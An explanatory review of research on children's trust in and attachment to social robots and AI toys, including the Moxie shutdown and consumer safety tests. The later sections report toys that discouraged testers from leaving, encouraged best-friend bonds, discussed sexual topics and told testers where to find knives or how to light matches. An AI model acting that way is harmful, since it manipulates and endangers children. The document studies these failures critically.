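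Many children say they would tell a robot a secret, but more think a robot could be their friend. *Robot-Mediated Interviews* cites a study by Fior and colleagues in which 85.9% of children thought a robot could be their friend, 67.4% would talk to it and 45.7% would share a secret with it.

Other studies record what children actually reveal. Stower and colleagues include experiments in which four- and five-year-olds could tell a robot a secret during a game, and others in which children aged seven to nine answered questions from KASPAR, a child-sized humanoid. Studies that compared robot and human interviewers mostly found no systematic difference. On average, social trust was slightly higher with a person (*d* = 0.14), but the interval ran from −0.11 to 0.38, so it is unclear whether children trusted one more than the other.

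In an experiment with 75 Dutch children aged 8 to 11, which Stower and colleagues also describe, children gave less intimate answers to an energetic NAO robot than to a calmer one. A child who wants to talk about something private may prefer a quiet listener, human or robot.

These confidences are also hard to interpret. A child may tell a robot a secret because the robot seems loyal, or because it seems unable to tell anyone. In the second case, the child would be treating the robot more like a diary than a trusted friend. Researchers could separate the two reasons by asking children whether the robot might repeat the secret to a teacher and whether that would be a betrayal. If a product stores notes about past conversations, a child who feels safe for either reason could be wrong.

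### Does warmth make children less critical?

A direct test would vary an agent's friendliness and its accuracy separately, then count how many mistakes children accept from each version. The closest experiment is *School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults* (Flanagan, Georgiou and colleagues, 2024), in which 168 children aged four to seven and 168 adults played a word game online with a video of either the robot NAO or a woman. In each of eight rounds, the robot or woman suggested one of three names for an unfamiliar object. The player chose a name and immediately found out whether it was right.

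The partner's first four suggestions were correct and the last four were wrong. After each mistake, one version of the partner said "oops I made a mistake". Another said the same and added "I am so sorry". A third pointed a finger and said it had given the wrong name on purpose.

The older children trusted their partners less than the younger children and the adults did, and became even more sceptical after mistakes. Trust fell fastest when the partner was wrong on purpose, and only the children, especially the older ones, rejected its help outright. But the older children kept trusting a robot for longer when it apologised, while an apology from the woman did not have this effect.

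That exception is the best evidence that an emotional display can make children less critical. The robot was no more accurate after apologising, so the apology was not a good reason to keep following it. However, the result comes only from the older children in one of six versions of the game, and each version had just 28 children of all ages. Another team would need to repeat it. Apologising also involves admitting an error, which may make a robot seem honest as well as kind, and asking for help may have had the same effect for Misty.

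Children do not seem to trust a robot more just because they like it more. In *Hurry Up, We Need to Find the Key!* (2021), 56 children met a robot with one of two motivational styles, one focused on gains and the other on avoiding mistakes. Children who met the more cautious robot liked it more (4.93 out of 5, against 4.66) but did not rate it as more competent or trustworthy. Conversely, children asked the attentive DragonBot more questions but did not like it more.

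The evidence suggests that warmth doesn't generally make school-age children believe what an agent tells them. They can like a robot and think it is kind but still prefer another source for facts. The evidence is less clear for children under seven, who are worse at separating niceness from intelligence. The experiments also lasted only minutes, so their results may not apply to a child who has talked to the same friendly agent every evening for months.

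Mistakes in the experiments were also unusually easy to notice. Brink and Wellman's inaccurate robot misnamed a teddy bear, and players in the word game learned at once whether a name was wrong. But a language model can give a wrong answer about something the child knows nothing about, in the same fluent and friendly tone as a right one. Older pupils may struggle as well. *Deception detection in educational AI* reports that Japanese middle-school students had difficulty with robots that used generative AI deceptively.

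Research reviewed by Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi suggests that children often prefer technology for plain facts, but not for personal, emotional or moral questions. An AI companion with a relational style invites those questions. It is still unknown whether using one for months would weaken a child's preference for asking a person.

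## Do children become attached to agents, and what happens when one is withdrawn?

Many children like robots and say they feel close to them, but there is little evidence that children become attached to robots in the full sense. A few turn to a familiar robot for comfort at night, and some cry when it stops working or they hear that it soon will. Many lose interest within weeks or months, and researchers have barely studied whether a robot can give a child the confidence to explore.

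Neither liking nor closeness is enough to show attachment. Most children could like a visiting magician and feel close to a classmate without wanting comfort from either of them after a nightmare.

### Four signs of attachment

The psychologists John Bowlby and Mary Ainsworth developed attachment theory in the mid-20th century to explain the bond between infants and the adults who look after them. Mitchell and Jeon, in *Exploring Emotional Connections*, list four behaviours that Ainsworth identified as signs of this bond. The table applies them to a child with a robot.

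| Sign | Good evidence | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Seeking nearness | The child keeps going to the robot for months, although other toys are available | The child plays with it when a researcher brings it |
| Distress at separation | The child misses this robot for days or weeks, and a new one does not help | The child is cross that a game has ended |
| Safe haven | The child goes to it when frightened or hurt, and calms down | The child says it is kind |
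| Secure base | The child tries more new things because the robot is there for support | The child learns words from it |

Mitchell and Jeon reviewed 30 studies of emotional bonds with robots. Only nine involved children, and 16 of the 30 lasted a day or less, which is too short to see whether anyone misses a robot. All 30 relied at least partly on people's own reports of their feelings, often through questionnaires that psychologists had written about friends, pets or consumer products. Only nine also used more objective measures, such as facial expressions or how often people used the robot. Much of what researchers call attachment to robots is therefore better described as liking or closeness.

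### The argument that AI companions meet all four

Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School makes the strongest claim. In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), he argues that people show all four signs of attachment to AI companions. His evidence comes mostly from adults, many of them users of the companion app Replika.

As evidence of nearness, he cites interviews with 14 Replika users, some of whom kept the app open while they worked or talked to it before bed. In a survey, Replika users rated their companion closer to them than anyone except a family member, whereas ChatGPT users rated ChatGPT below all their human relationships. Fluent conversation is therefore not enough to create this closeness, which may depend on how a companion behaves or who chooses to use one.

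The evidence on separation comes from changes to the software. When Replika removed erotic role-play, users' posts on Reddit became sadder, and more users wrote about losing their companion. The reaction was stronger than when OpenAI replaced GPT-4 with GPT-5. Replika users who imagined losing their companion expected to mourn it more than they would any other technology, but less than a pet.

As evidence of a safe haven, De Freitas describes experiments in which talking to an AI companion temporarily relieved loneliness, about as well as talking to a stranger. In another study, daily texting with a companion helped less than daily texting with a randomly chosen person. For a secure base, he relies partly on a six-week study in which students who used a wellness companion came to feel more connected to their university than students who did not. He calls the secure-base claim the most tentative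 of the four, and feeling connected to a university is quite different from exploring the world with a companion's support.

These findings come from different groups of people, so they do not show that any one user formed a bond that had all four features. They also provide little evidence about children. The only participants below university age were 1,060 American teenagers in a survey, 12% of whom had used AI companions for emotional or mental health support. A teenager can seek such support, such as advice about a bad day, without being attached to the chatbot.

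De Freitas calls AI companions "hyper attachment" objects because they combine qualities that other objects of attachment have only in part. A celebrity seems to have an inner life but does not answer, and a pet responds and never criticises but cannot express sympathy in words. An AI companion answers, sounds sympathetic, approves of what the user feels and is available at any hour. This combination may well make attachment more likely, but it cannot show how strong the bond is, and in his own evidence on mourning, AI companions rank below pets.

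His account of caregiving may matter more for children. Attachment leads people to seek protection when distressed, while a separate urge leads them to protect others who seem vulnerable. A companion that says it is lonely can appeal to both. A user who leaves then gives up a source of comfort and seems to abandon someone in need, which is why some chatbots' attempts to keep users from leaving may be so effective.

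De Freitas predicts from this that guilt appeals should work better on people who are already attached, and that feeling responsible for an AI should help explain why some users withdraw from other people. He thinks adolescents may be especially vulnerable because their sensitivity to social cues develops faster than their impulse control. Nobody has yet tested either prediction in children, but separating the urge to give care from the urge to receive it helps explain how they behave with robots. A child who gets up early to feed a Tamagotchi, for example, is acting more like a parent than like an infant who wants a parent.

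### What makes children feel close to a robot

Researchers know more about closeness than about attachment. Van Straten and colleagues reviewed studies published between 2000 and 2017 and found that children tended to feel closer to robots that responded to them. Emotional interaction also seemed to increase closeness, as did giving the robot the role of a younger creature that could do less than the child. Six studies supported the effect of the robot's role, which fits both De Freitas's idea about caregiving and the experiment in which children felt closer to a scared robot if it asked for their help.

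The effects of other features were less clear. Adapting a robot to the individual child gave inconsistent results. Touching the robot, for example by holding its hand, seemed to matter more than whether it had a physical body.

Children felt closest to people, then to robots, then to ordinary objects. They also had the most fun with a friend, less with a robot and the least alone. These rankings are somewhat reassuring, but few of the 86 studies could have detected a bond that grows slowly, because 60 collected their data at a single point in time and only one was reported to have taken place entirely in a home.

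The review also found almost nothing on why these features raise closeness. A responsive robot might seem more alive, make a child feel heard or simply be more fun. Only one study explicitly tested how children's experience of a robot related to closeness or trust. *A Two-Month Field Trial in an Elementary School* (Kanda, Sato and colleagues, 2007) found that children who were more engaged with the robot were also keener to befriend it, but this correlation cannot show whether the engagement or the wish to befriend the robot came first.

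Later work by the same Amsterdam group suggests that first impressions are a poor guide to a lasting relationship. De Jong and colleagues surveyed 570 children aged eight and nine, and up to 82% were willing to have a robot at home after watching only a video clip of it. Kühne led a study in which children of the same age met a robot several times. *The robot that stayed* (Zhao and McEwen, 2025) reports that these children saw the robot as most human-like at their first meeting and generally less so afterwards. Some continued to see it as moderately or very human-like, which a group average would hide.

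### When the novelty wears off

Children often crowd round a new robot and then lose interest, a pattern known as the novelty effect. In an earlier trial, Kanda's team put two robots in a school corridor for two weeks. Children crowded round them at first, but most had lost interest after a week. The team thought the robots had raised expectations they could not meet.

In the two-month trial, the humanoid robot Robovie did better, and many children kept interacting with it throughout. Kanda and his co-authors concluded that it seemed to have formed friendly relationships with them. Children who felt they could be friends with Robovie kept coming back, while those who thought of it as a machine lost interest. Believing in the friendship may have kept the returning children playing, or they may have come to believe in it because they enjoyed the games.

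Zhao and McEwen describe a nine-week school trial by Kanda's team in which children played with the robot less often over time. By the eighth week they treated it as an ordinary member of the class, and they worked together on an information board about its character. Children can evidently play with a robot less often and still be interested in it.

Serholt and Barendregt (2016), in *Robots Tutoring Children*, studied pupils at a Swedish school over three and a half months. The upper half of a NAO robot, fixed to a large touchscreen table, taught map reading and adjusted its teaching to each pupil's apparent mood. Thirty pupils aged 10 to 13 completed at least three sessions. The researchers filmed their reactions when the robot greeted them, praised their earlier work or asked whether they were ready.

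The pupils responded slightly less over time, but in the third session many still looked at the robot's face, nodded or said yes, even though the researchers had told them that it could not understand speech. One pupil told it, "I know you can't hear me, but I'm talking to you anyway." The few who went from chatting to ignoring it were mainly 13-year-olds, who seemed disappointed by what it could do. The team had chosen pupils who kept coming, so the results may understate how many lost interest.

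Pupils often asked the researcher whether the robot's praise really depended on how well they had done. The researcher thought this meant they wanted an exclusive relationship with the robot. A simpler explanation is that they wanted to know whether they had earned the praise. Serholt and Barendregt doubt that the pupils had formed the kind of lasting bond people form with each other, and suggest that some of the responses may have been automatic politeness.

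Younger children's feelings towards a robot can fade less over time. *Measuring Young Children's Long-Term Relationships with Social Robots* (Kory Westlund, Park and colleagues, 2018) followed 44 Boston children, nearly all aged five or six. Each child swapped stories with Tega, a fluffy robot, in seven sessions over about two months. Tega worked without a hidden operator, used the children's names and sometimes mentioned stories they had told together. After the first and last sessions, the children chose which of seven pairs of increasingly overlapping circles best showed their relationship with various people and things.

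| Average closeness, from 1 to 7 | After first session | After last session |
|---|---|---|
| Best friend | 4.82 | 5.03 |
| Parent | 4.84 | 5.24 |
| Pet or favourite toy | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Tega | 4.55 | 5.10 |
| A film villain they disliked | 1.81 | 1.77 |

Tega's score rose the most, but the increase was not significant (p = 0.092). The scores for friends, parents and pets or toys also rose, perhaps because the children had become used to the circles. The evidence that the children opened up to the robot was stronger. Tega talked about something it was bad at and asked them about their own weaknesses and strengths. They told it an average of 1.11 things near the beginning of the study and 1.57 at the end.

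Over the same period the children became less sure that Tega really liked them. Their average answer fell from 1.76 to 1.37 on a scale from 0 to 2. They may have noticed how little the robot could say about them. If a child feels close to a robot but doubts that it likes them back, the relationship starts to resemble a parasocial bond with a cartoon character. Boys at two of the three schools were the least convinced that Tega liked them, and five-year-olds were less likely than six-year-olds to think it really wanted to be friends.

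The table also shows why closeness is a poor measure of attachment. After seven meetings, the children placed Tega almost level with their parents. *Exploring the Effects of a Social Robot's Speech Entrainment and Backstory* reports another experiment, in which 86 children aged three to eight felt about as close to Tega after one meeting as to a parent, pet or favourite toy. No child forms a bond like the one with a parent in a single visit. The circles probably measure how warmly a child feels towards someone at that moment, which matters, but they do not show whom the child would go to for comfort after a fall.

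Children's speech may reveal a growing relationship without researchers having to ask about it. In *A Long-Term Study of Young Children's Rapport, Social Emulation, and Language Learning*, Kory-Westlund and Breazeal (2019) analysed eight storytelling sessions with a DragonBot over about two months. The 17 children, aged four to six, copied more of the robot's language over time, and those who copied more of its phrases also did better on a vocabulary test. People tend to copy the speech of those they get on with, so the increase in copying suggests growing rapport, but it could also come from hearing the same phrases more often.

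### Four years with a reading robot

Families who live with a robot for years can provide evidence that school studies cannot. In 2025 Zhao and McEwen returned to 19 families in the Toronto area who had taken part in a 2021 study of Luka, a 24 cm tall robot that reads picture books aloud. The children had been three to six years old in the first study and were now seven to ten, and 18 of the families still had the robot.

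Families reported that use of the robot dropped sharply after the first year and stayed low, which gives little reason to think the children sought to be near it. Many parents kept it as a souvenir of the time when their child was learning to read. Others used it to play music or handed it down to a younger sibling.

Eight children said the agent was like a friend or a member of the family. One of them, nine-year-old Lucas, called it "kind of like my little brother". Ten suggested that it had feelings or got lonely if left switched off, though usually with an embarrassed laugh.

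The clearest example of a safe haven is Ella, aged eight, who was anxious about the dark. She took Luka to her room to hear a story or soft music because, her mother said, it made her feel that someone was there. An audio player or a blanket might have soothed her in the same way. Zhao and McEwen compare Luka to a transitional object, the psychologist's term for a blanket or teddy bear that comforts a young child learning to cope with separation.

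Nine-year-old Ethan gave the clearest example of distress. When the family left Luka unplugged and its battery ran out, he cried, "He's dead! We killed him!" He sighed with relief when it started up again, and the family has kept it charged ever since. His distress was brief, and his words suggest guilt at having neglected the robot more than fear of being left without it.

Only one child gave Luka away, to a younger cousin, and she had stopped using it by about age seven. Her mother thought the girl had always seen it as a tool and had never been keen to pretend it was alive. This matches the pattern in Kanda's classroom, but a single family is weak evidence for it.

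Another reason for caution is that the families had bought the robot themselves and were recalling four years of family life in front of researchers interested in it. The paper also contradicts itself about the family that gave Luka away, elsewhere describing them as displaying the robot under a name plaque. Still, no child showed acute distress in the interviews, although one became tearful when remembering how much they used to love the robot.

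### Looking after a robot

Ethan's reaction fits other signs that children want to look after robots. In one study, researchers brought the small humanoid QRIO into a classroom of toddlers for 45 sessions over five months. Cagiltay, Michaelis and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Children's Preferences for Taking Care of a Social Robot*, report that the toddlers hugged QRIO and put a blanket over it while saying "night-night". They gave it more care than a robotic toy that could not move, which they sometimes treated roughly.

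Cagiltay and colleagues asked ten children aged 8 to 12 and their families how they would look after a robot at home. The families suggested feeding it by charging it, keeping it away from the stairs, helping it fall asleep and making sure it got enough love. The team hopes such tasks will keep families interested, because most people in earlier studies stopped using social robots within six months. The team also tested two bedtime routines with the robot Misty, but each group had only five children, too few to tell reliably which routine made children feel closer to it.

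In one of the experiments that Mitchell and Jeon reviewed, 60 adults felt more attached to a robot that looked after them than to one they looked after. Children might respond differently, since they are used to being cared for and have fewer chances to be in charge. If children stay with a robot because they want to care for it, switching it off could feel more like letting a pet die than losing a parent.

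### The closure of Moxie

In December 2024 many families had to explain such a loss. Moxie was a robot for children, about 35 cm tall, with a large expressive face and a soft body for hugging. The company Embodied sold it for $799. According to Heise's *Networked children's robot Moxie AI dies because company is bankrupt*, it was meant especially for children with social and emotional difficulties. Moxie used a language model that Embodied paid to run in the cloud, so it could not talk without the company's servers.

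Early that month Embodied announced that it was closing because a critical funding round had fallen through. It warned customers in an FAQ, quoted by the Latin Times, that the robots would stop working "within days". Only customers who had bought one in the previous 30 days could expect a refund.

Embodied did not offer children a structured way to say goodbye. Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024) noted that parents had to explain why a beloved companion was "essentially, dying". AppleInsider's *The death of a robot designed for autistic children* included a post about a father who had to tell his daughter, and the comment that to a child this feels like "a death of a family member". Popular Science's *‘I love you… goodbye’* described several videos of children crying while their parents tried to explain that Moxie would no longer speak to them.

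The robots lasted longer than Embodied had predicted. Former Embodied engineers developed OpenMoxie, software that lets families run the robot from their own computer. In a letter to owners, *OpenMoxie Release*, Embodied thanked them for their patience "as we work to keep Moxie’s spirit alive" and said that its servers would close by 30 January. Six Degrees of Robotics' *What Happens When Robots Die?* reports that the servers closed on that date in 2025. Families whose robots had not already received a particular update could not use OpenMoxie.

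Parents posted the videos in early December, but Embodied's servers ran until the end of January, so the children were probably crying at the news that Moxie would be shut down. Psychologists would call this anticipated loss. It may be just as painful as the loss itself, but the videos do not show how children cope in the weeks after the robot stops working.

The videos show that the news upset some children badly, but not how common this was, because a parent is more likely to film a sobbing child than a calm one. A child may also cry because a parent looks upset or uses the word "dying". Children cry when they lose balloons and cuddly toys, so tears alone do not distinguish attachment from disappointment.

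Separation distress in Bowlby's sense lasts longer than a tearful farewell and is about one particular figure. An attached child would keep asking for Moxie, might sleep badly or search for it, and would not be satisfied with another robot. Turkle observed that most children whose Furbies broke wanted their own Furby "cured". This is closer to evidence of separation distress than a video of a child crying at a farewell, though it does not show how long the children were sad. Adults can react strongly too. Zhao and McEwen mention that some Japanese owners held funerals for their AIBO robot dogs after Sony stopped supporting them.

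Moxie's users may also have been unusual. Losing a robot they talked to every day could hurt children who find it hard to make friends more than it would hurt most children. Or they may miss a useful routine more than the robot itself. The news reports do not say how often the children used Moxie, whom else they turned to when upset, or how they were doing a month later.

Moxie also differed from older toys and characters in how the relationship ended. Children usually drift away from a cartoon character when they are ready, and families who owned Luka could retire it gradually because its basic functions worked offline. Moxie was withdrawn when a funding round failed, whether or not children were ready.

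A better study of such a closure would begin before the servers shut down. Every few days, parents could record how often their child asked for the robot, how the child slept and whom the child went to for comfort. Researchers could compare these children with others who had lost a favourite toy or whose tablet had broken. OpenMoxie would also have allowed another test, since some robots could be restored while others remained unusable. If a child had been attached to Moxie itself, getting the same robot back should have helped much more than getting an equally entertaining new one.

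## What happens when young children play with AI toys?

Preschool children who played with a talking plush toy for the first time hugged it, kissed it and told it they loved it, although it often misunderstood them. School-age children who played with toys from the same company were curious at first but grew frustrated, and some eventually insulted the toys and joked about throwing them away. These findings come from two studies with 22 children in total. There is almost no research on children who live with an AI toy for months.

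*A scoping review of children's play with GenAI toys* searched four databases for studies of toys that use generative AI, meaning systems such as language models that produce new content. Only seven of the 346 results were studies of toys designed for children aged five and under. These covered teaching children about AI, designing toys and users' experiences. The review found little or no evidence on how the toys affect young children's education, development, mental health or privacy.

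In November 2026, a coalition of child safety groups counted more than 50 AI toys on Amazon's US site, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). Many listings promoted the toys for children as young as three but showed age settings of 16 to 18.

### Fourteen children meet Gabbo

Emily Goodacre and Jenny Gibson published the first report of their year-long project on AI toys and the under-fives in March 2026. The University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* describes how they surveyed early-years staff, then held focus groups and workshops with practitioners and 19 leaders of children's charities. They also filmed 14 children playing with Gabbo, a soft toy made by Curio, at children's centres in London. Afterwards they interviewed each child and a parent, using a drawing activity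 to help them talk. The children were three to five years old, according to AcademicJobs, and the project focused on areas with high disadvantage.

Children hugged and kissed Gabbo and said they loved it, and one suggested a game of hide-and-seek. Goodacre cautions that this may simply reflect their vivid imaginations. Young children also kiss ordinary teddy bears, and the study did not compare Gabbo with a silent version, so it cannot show how much of the affection came from the toy's ability to talk. It also cannot show attachment, because the children were meeting Gabbo for the first time.

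Gabbo often responded poorly to children. It sometimes ignored children who interrupted it and mistook parents' voices for the child's, and several children became visibly frustrated. When a five-year-old said "I love you", it replied with a reminder to "ensure interactions adhere to the guidelines provided". When a three-year-old offered it an imaginary present, it said it could not open the present and changed the subject.

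In the most worrying exchange, another three-year-old said, "I'm sad." Gabbo misheard and answered, "Don’t worry! I’m a happy little bot. Let’s keep the fun going." Goodacre and Gibson note that this may have signalled to the child that the sadness was unimportant. Goodacre is more concerned that children may start telling a toy how they feel instead of telling an adult, and get comfort from neither. The filmed sessions could not test this, but the exchange shows how a toy could fail to comfort a child who was alone with it.

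Goodacre and Gibson kept the study small so that they could watch each child closely. That is a good way to discover what can go wrong and a poor way to find out how often it does. Suppose that none of the 14 children had cried when the toy was taken away. The highest true rate of crying, *p*, that would still give such a result 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − *p*)¹⁴ = 0.05

which makes *p* about 0.19. Nearly one child in five could react badly, and a study of this size might still miss it.

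Most of the parents and educators thought AI toys could help children learn to communicate. One parent said, "If it's sold, I want to buy it." Many also worried about what the toy recorded and about children forming one-sided bonds with it. One practitioner described a toy that children "think loves them back, but doesn't". In the survey, 69% of practitioners said the sector needed more guidance, and nearly half did not know where to find reliable information on AI safety for young children. AcademicJobs gives the number of respondents as 39, so those figures represent about 27 and 19 people.

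*Is it a friend, or is it a robot?*, which appears to describe the same consultation, reports that early-years staff could accept a role for these toys in language and communication but not in friendship. They also feared that any benefits would reach only families who could afford the toys. Responsive replies helped children learn from Dora and Elinor, so the hope about language is reasonable. But those characters followed a script, and it may be hard to keep a toy that chats with a child every day from becoming a friend.

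### From curiosity to insults

Curio's toys were less well received at the University of Washington. *Toys that listen, talk, and play* (Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) describes two sessions in October 2025 with eight children aged 6 to 11. In small groups with an adult, the children played with Gabbo, Grem or a plush rocket called Grok. Each session included 45 minutes of play and design work.

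At first the children treated the toys much like new classmates, asking about their names, birthdays and favourite things. When one toy said its favourite number was seven, three children squealed and a girl the researchers call Ivy hugged it. Ivy was later disappointed that the toy had no phone number, because she wanted it to be able to talk to them at any time. A boy called Elias tickled a toy's toes and wished it would laugh.

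The children became frustrated when they tried to direct the toys. The command to end a conversation was "go to sleep". Elias tried "Go to bed" and then asked the toy to go to bed "for like two seconds", but it kept suggesting things to do. He said it "didn't listen to me like 26 million times". When children asked for music, a toy sometimes told them to use Curio's app, and two boys called such replies advertising. One girl, Nina, asked for a story and got either silence or a question about what she would like to do today.

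At first the children kept trying by repeating themselves, speaking louder, holding the toys closer, shaking them and banging them on the head. Two boys said that Amazon's voice assistant Alexa interrupted less and answered faster than the toys. One of them thought an Alexa inside a stuffed toy would be fine, so the plush body apparently didn't bother him.

Some of the children then began testing the toys' limits. Joon asked for a calculation with a made-up number and cheered when the toy could not follow. Logan found it "weird when a stuffie knows 12 times 12". Children called the toys ugly, dumb, fake and evil, and Ivy, who had hugged one, joked about throwing it in the ocean. The toys responded with compliments, apologies and offers to have more fun. When Joon talked about killing Grok, the toy misinterpreted this as "killing rocks" and carried on.

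Dangol and colleagues argue that this constant friendliness encouraged the children to go further, because nothing they said had any consequences. They also worry that such a toy could teach young children that any way of treating others is acceptable. The first claim fits what happened, but the study didn't test it by giving any children a toy that objected. The second is speculation, and the paper notes that breaking toys and pretending to be aggressive are part of how children normally explore limits.

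The researchers ask whether toys should set boundaries or "signal discomfort". A toy that complains of being hurt might get children to treat it more politely by encouraging the false belief that it has feelings. Most of the children who heard Robovie protest at being put in the closet later said that it had feelings. A toy could instead end the game after an insult without claiming to be upset.

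The children also completed comics in which an AI toy had done something unexpected. In one, the toy revealed a child's secret to the family. Elias drew himself throwing it in the trash, while Ivy thought it should apologise and decided not to tell it secrets again. In another, the toy forgot a child's friends and asked for a paid subscription to extend its memory, and Sofia questioned whether she needed to pay $4.99 a month. The drawings show that some children would treat it as a betrayal if a toy revealed their secrets, but they don't show what children expect from a toy, because the researchers invented the problems.

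### Why the two groups reacted differently

The children's reactions in the two studies overlapped. Some of the London children also became frustrated, and Ivy both hugged a toy and joked about dumping it. Neither study counted how many children were mainly affectionate or mainly hostile.

Age probably explains part of the difference. The youngest child in Washington was six, and the London children were three to five. Older children know more about what a machine should be able to do, and in the word game with NAO they became more sceptical after mistakes than younger ones did. When a toy fails to answer a question, a seven-year-old may test what else it cannot do, while a three-year-old may be content to hug it.

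The settings were also very different. The London children were meeting Gabbo for the first time at a children's centre, and a parent joined the interview afterwards. The Washington children belonged to a group that regularly helps adults design technology, and three of the eight used AI every day. The researchers asked the children in this group to list likes, dislikes and design ideas, which gave them a reason to look for faults.

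Playing in a group may have mattered as much as age. Children who tease a toy in front of friends get a laugh, which rewards them even if the toy does nothing interesting. These toys also work poorly with several speakers. For example, when Ivy asked Grem whether it liked swimming in the dump, the toy addressed its answer to "Nina".

Poor speech recognition made play worse in both groups, so it cannot easily explain why one group was more hostile. The fixed command for stopping the toy caused some of the trouble in Washington, and it would have been annoying even if the toy had recognized every word. To separate the effects of age and group size, researchers could give the same toy to four-year-olds and eight-year-olds, some playing alone and others in threes.

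### The toys children would make themselves

School-age children do not always respond to AI toys with hostility. In Xiao and colleagues' ToyTalk workshop, 76 children aged seven to nine at five American schools designed talking versions of familiar toys over two weeks. Nearly half of the 71 toys the researchers could identify were stuffed animals or similar creatures. Others included dolls, cars, a guitar and a tennis ball.

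| What the child wanted the toy to do | Children, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Help or look after people, such as by tidying up or helping with homework | 29 |
| Keep people company or cheer them up | 16 |
| Play, entertain or go on adventures | 16 |
| Do something fantastical, such as fly or freeze time | 8 |
| Unclear | 2 |

Two-thirds of the children gave their toys warm qualities such as kindness, while few mentioned intelligence. 41 children also set a rule that the toy must not be rude or mean, and 27 said it must not hurt anyone.

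Fewer than a quarter of the children made companionship or emotional support the toy's main purpose. But the software prompted them for the toy's "job or special purpose", which encourages children to describe something useful. They also had word banks to help them choose personality traits, and they were working in a classroom with a teacher. Children designing a toy alone at home might ask for something different.

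Once the toys could talk, most of the children's messages tested what the toys were like (1,541 of 2,539 messages from 68 children). About 87% of these were about who the toy was, what it knew and what it could do. The rest, roughly 200, tested its memory or its relationship with the child. When a toy did not behave as expected, children usually corrected it, persisted or tested it again, and few changed its settings.

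This resembles the early curiosity in Washington, but the workshop taught children to check the toy's answers, and teachers could switch on a mode that deliberately inserted factual errors. ToyTalk also used a small language model, so its failures are a poor guide to how the best models would perform.

### What parents hope for and fear

Parents see many features of AI that joins in pretend play as both useful and dangerous. *Understanding Parents' Complex Views of AI for Children's Pretend Play* (Oh, Namvarpour and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with ten American parents, each with at least one child aged 4 to 15. The researchers described this kind of AI to the parents and showed them two storyboards of difficult cases.

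The parents thought an AI that could play characters and adapt to a child might make role play accessible to more children or help adults join in. But they feared that the same abilities could weaken children's imagination, create emotional attachment and reduce the time children spend with people. They also doubted that they could manage their children's use of it, and opposed AI in play unless they understood how it worked and what its long-term effects would be. The interviews show how parents think about an idea, and ten people are too few to show how common each view is.

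How much to worry about AI toys harming imagination depends partly on how much pretend play matters. Oh and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 34 studies that linked pretend play to social competence, with a stronger link for the quality of play than for the amount. They also cite Lillard and colleagues, who doubt that the evidence shows pretend play causes broad improvements in development. A toy that interrupts make-believe may spoil something children value, but how much it would set back their development is uncertain.

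Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) summarises a national poll that asked American parents of young children about AI toys. Helping a child learn was extremely or very important to 70% of parents. Only 22% wanted the toys to serve as companions, while 56% explicitly did not, and 63% expected the toys to affect traditional play. Makers who present a toy as both a tutor and a best friend are therefore combining a role many parents want with one they do not.

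### What testers got the toys to say

Consumer groups have tested more AI toys than academic researchers have. The best-known tests come from the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group that reports on toy safety every year. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) tested four toys: Curio's Grok, FoloToy's teddy bear Kumma, the robot Miko 3 and a small robot called Robot MINI. Some discussed sexual topics in depth or gave advice on where to find matches or knives. Safeguards varied between toys and sometimes failed entirely.

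When testers said they had to go, two of the four toys sometimes discouraged them from leaving. If De Freitas is right about guilt appeals, this would work best on children already fond of the toy. SAN's *Dangerous imported AI toys on the market this holiday season* quotes PIRG's finding that none of the toys let parents set a time limit or require breaks.

PIRG tested seven toys in 2026. Daily Voice reports that two of them, the GoLabs AI Panda and the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, talked explicitly about sex and helped testers find dangerous objects. The panda listed ten places to look for knives and explained how to light a match. Both toys became less reliable as conversations went on. The bunny, which its maker markets for children as young as three, had also given explicit answers the year before.

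Kumma, however, had improved. FoloToy suspended sales in 2025 after PIRG's first report, and a year later the bear cut off inappropriate conversations even during long chats. This shows that a company can fix at least the failures that testers publicise. *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* (Belsky, 2026) reports that Amazon, Walmart and Macy's also removed products that a watchdog report had flagged.

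Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews media for families, tested Grem, Miko 3 and a plush toy called Bondu in a separate assessment. Its researchers used accounts set to ages 6 to 13 and judged 27% of the toys' outputs inappropriate for children. These included content about self-harm and drugs, risky advice and unsafe role play. The toys also encouraged friendship. CapRadio's *Study warns AI toys pose unacceptable risks to young children* (2026) reports that they agreed with the statement "I think you're my best friend" and said things like "I really look forward to our chats."

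The testers deliberately asked about sensitive topics, which most six-year-olds rarely raise, so the 27% figure does not show how often a toy's replies will be unsuitable in ordinary play. Common Sense Media contrasts its figure with the 4% of parents who said that their child's AI toy had said something inappropriate, and concludes that the actual rate is much higher. The two figures cannot be compared directly, because the first is a share of replies and the second is a share of families. The parents' figure may still be too low, because a third of those whose children used AI toys were unsure whether a toy had said anything inappropriate.

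A rare failure can matter when a child talks to a toy every day. Suppose that one reply in 1,000 is unsafe and that a child hears 50 replies a day. The chance of at least one unsafe reply is then about 5% on any one day, but over 30 days it is

1 − 0.999¹⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.78

A researcher who films one play session would probably not see an AI toy's safeguards fail. Testers who deliberately try to make them fail are much more likely to find a problem, but they cannot tell how often a child would encounter it in ordinary play. The risk also depends on how long each conversation lasts, because safeguards tend to weaken in long ones.

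These tests provide weaker evidence about attachment. Common Sense Media says that toys create attachment by remembering conversations, using the child's name and calling themselves friends. Its researchers could confirm that the toys had these features, but only a study of children could show whether the features cause attachment.

### If the toys stop failing

Much of the frustration in London and Washington came from faults that companies may soon correct. Language models have improved quickly since the Washington sessions in 2025, and some of the replies children received already look dated. Other problems come from choices about the product, and a better model alone would not fix them.

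| Problem | Likely cause | Would better AI fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| Gabbo gave a cheerful answer to "I'm sad" | Speech recognition | Probably, if it also hears young children well |
| It refused an imaginary present | The model took the offer literally | Probably |
| It answered "I love you" with a notice about guidelines | Clumsy safeguards | Probably |
| A toy kept talking after "go to bed" | A fixed stop command | Only if the maker lets it accept other phrases |
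| A toy sent children to an app | Product design | No |
| A toy discouraged a tester from leaving | Its instructions, or habits the model learned in training | Not necessarily, and it might become more persuasive |

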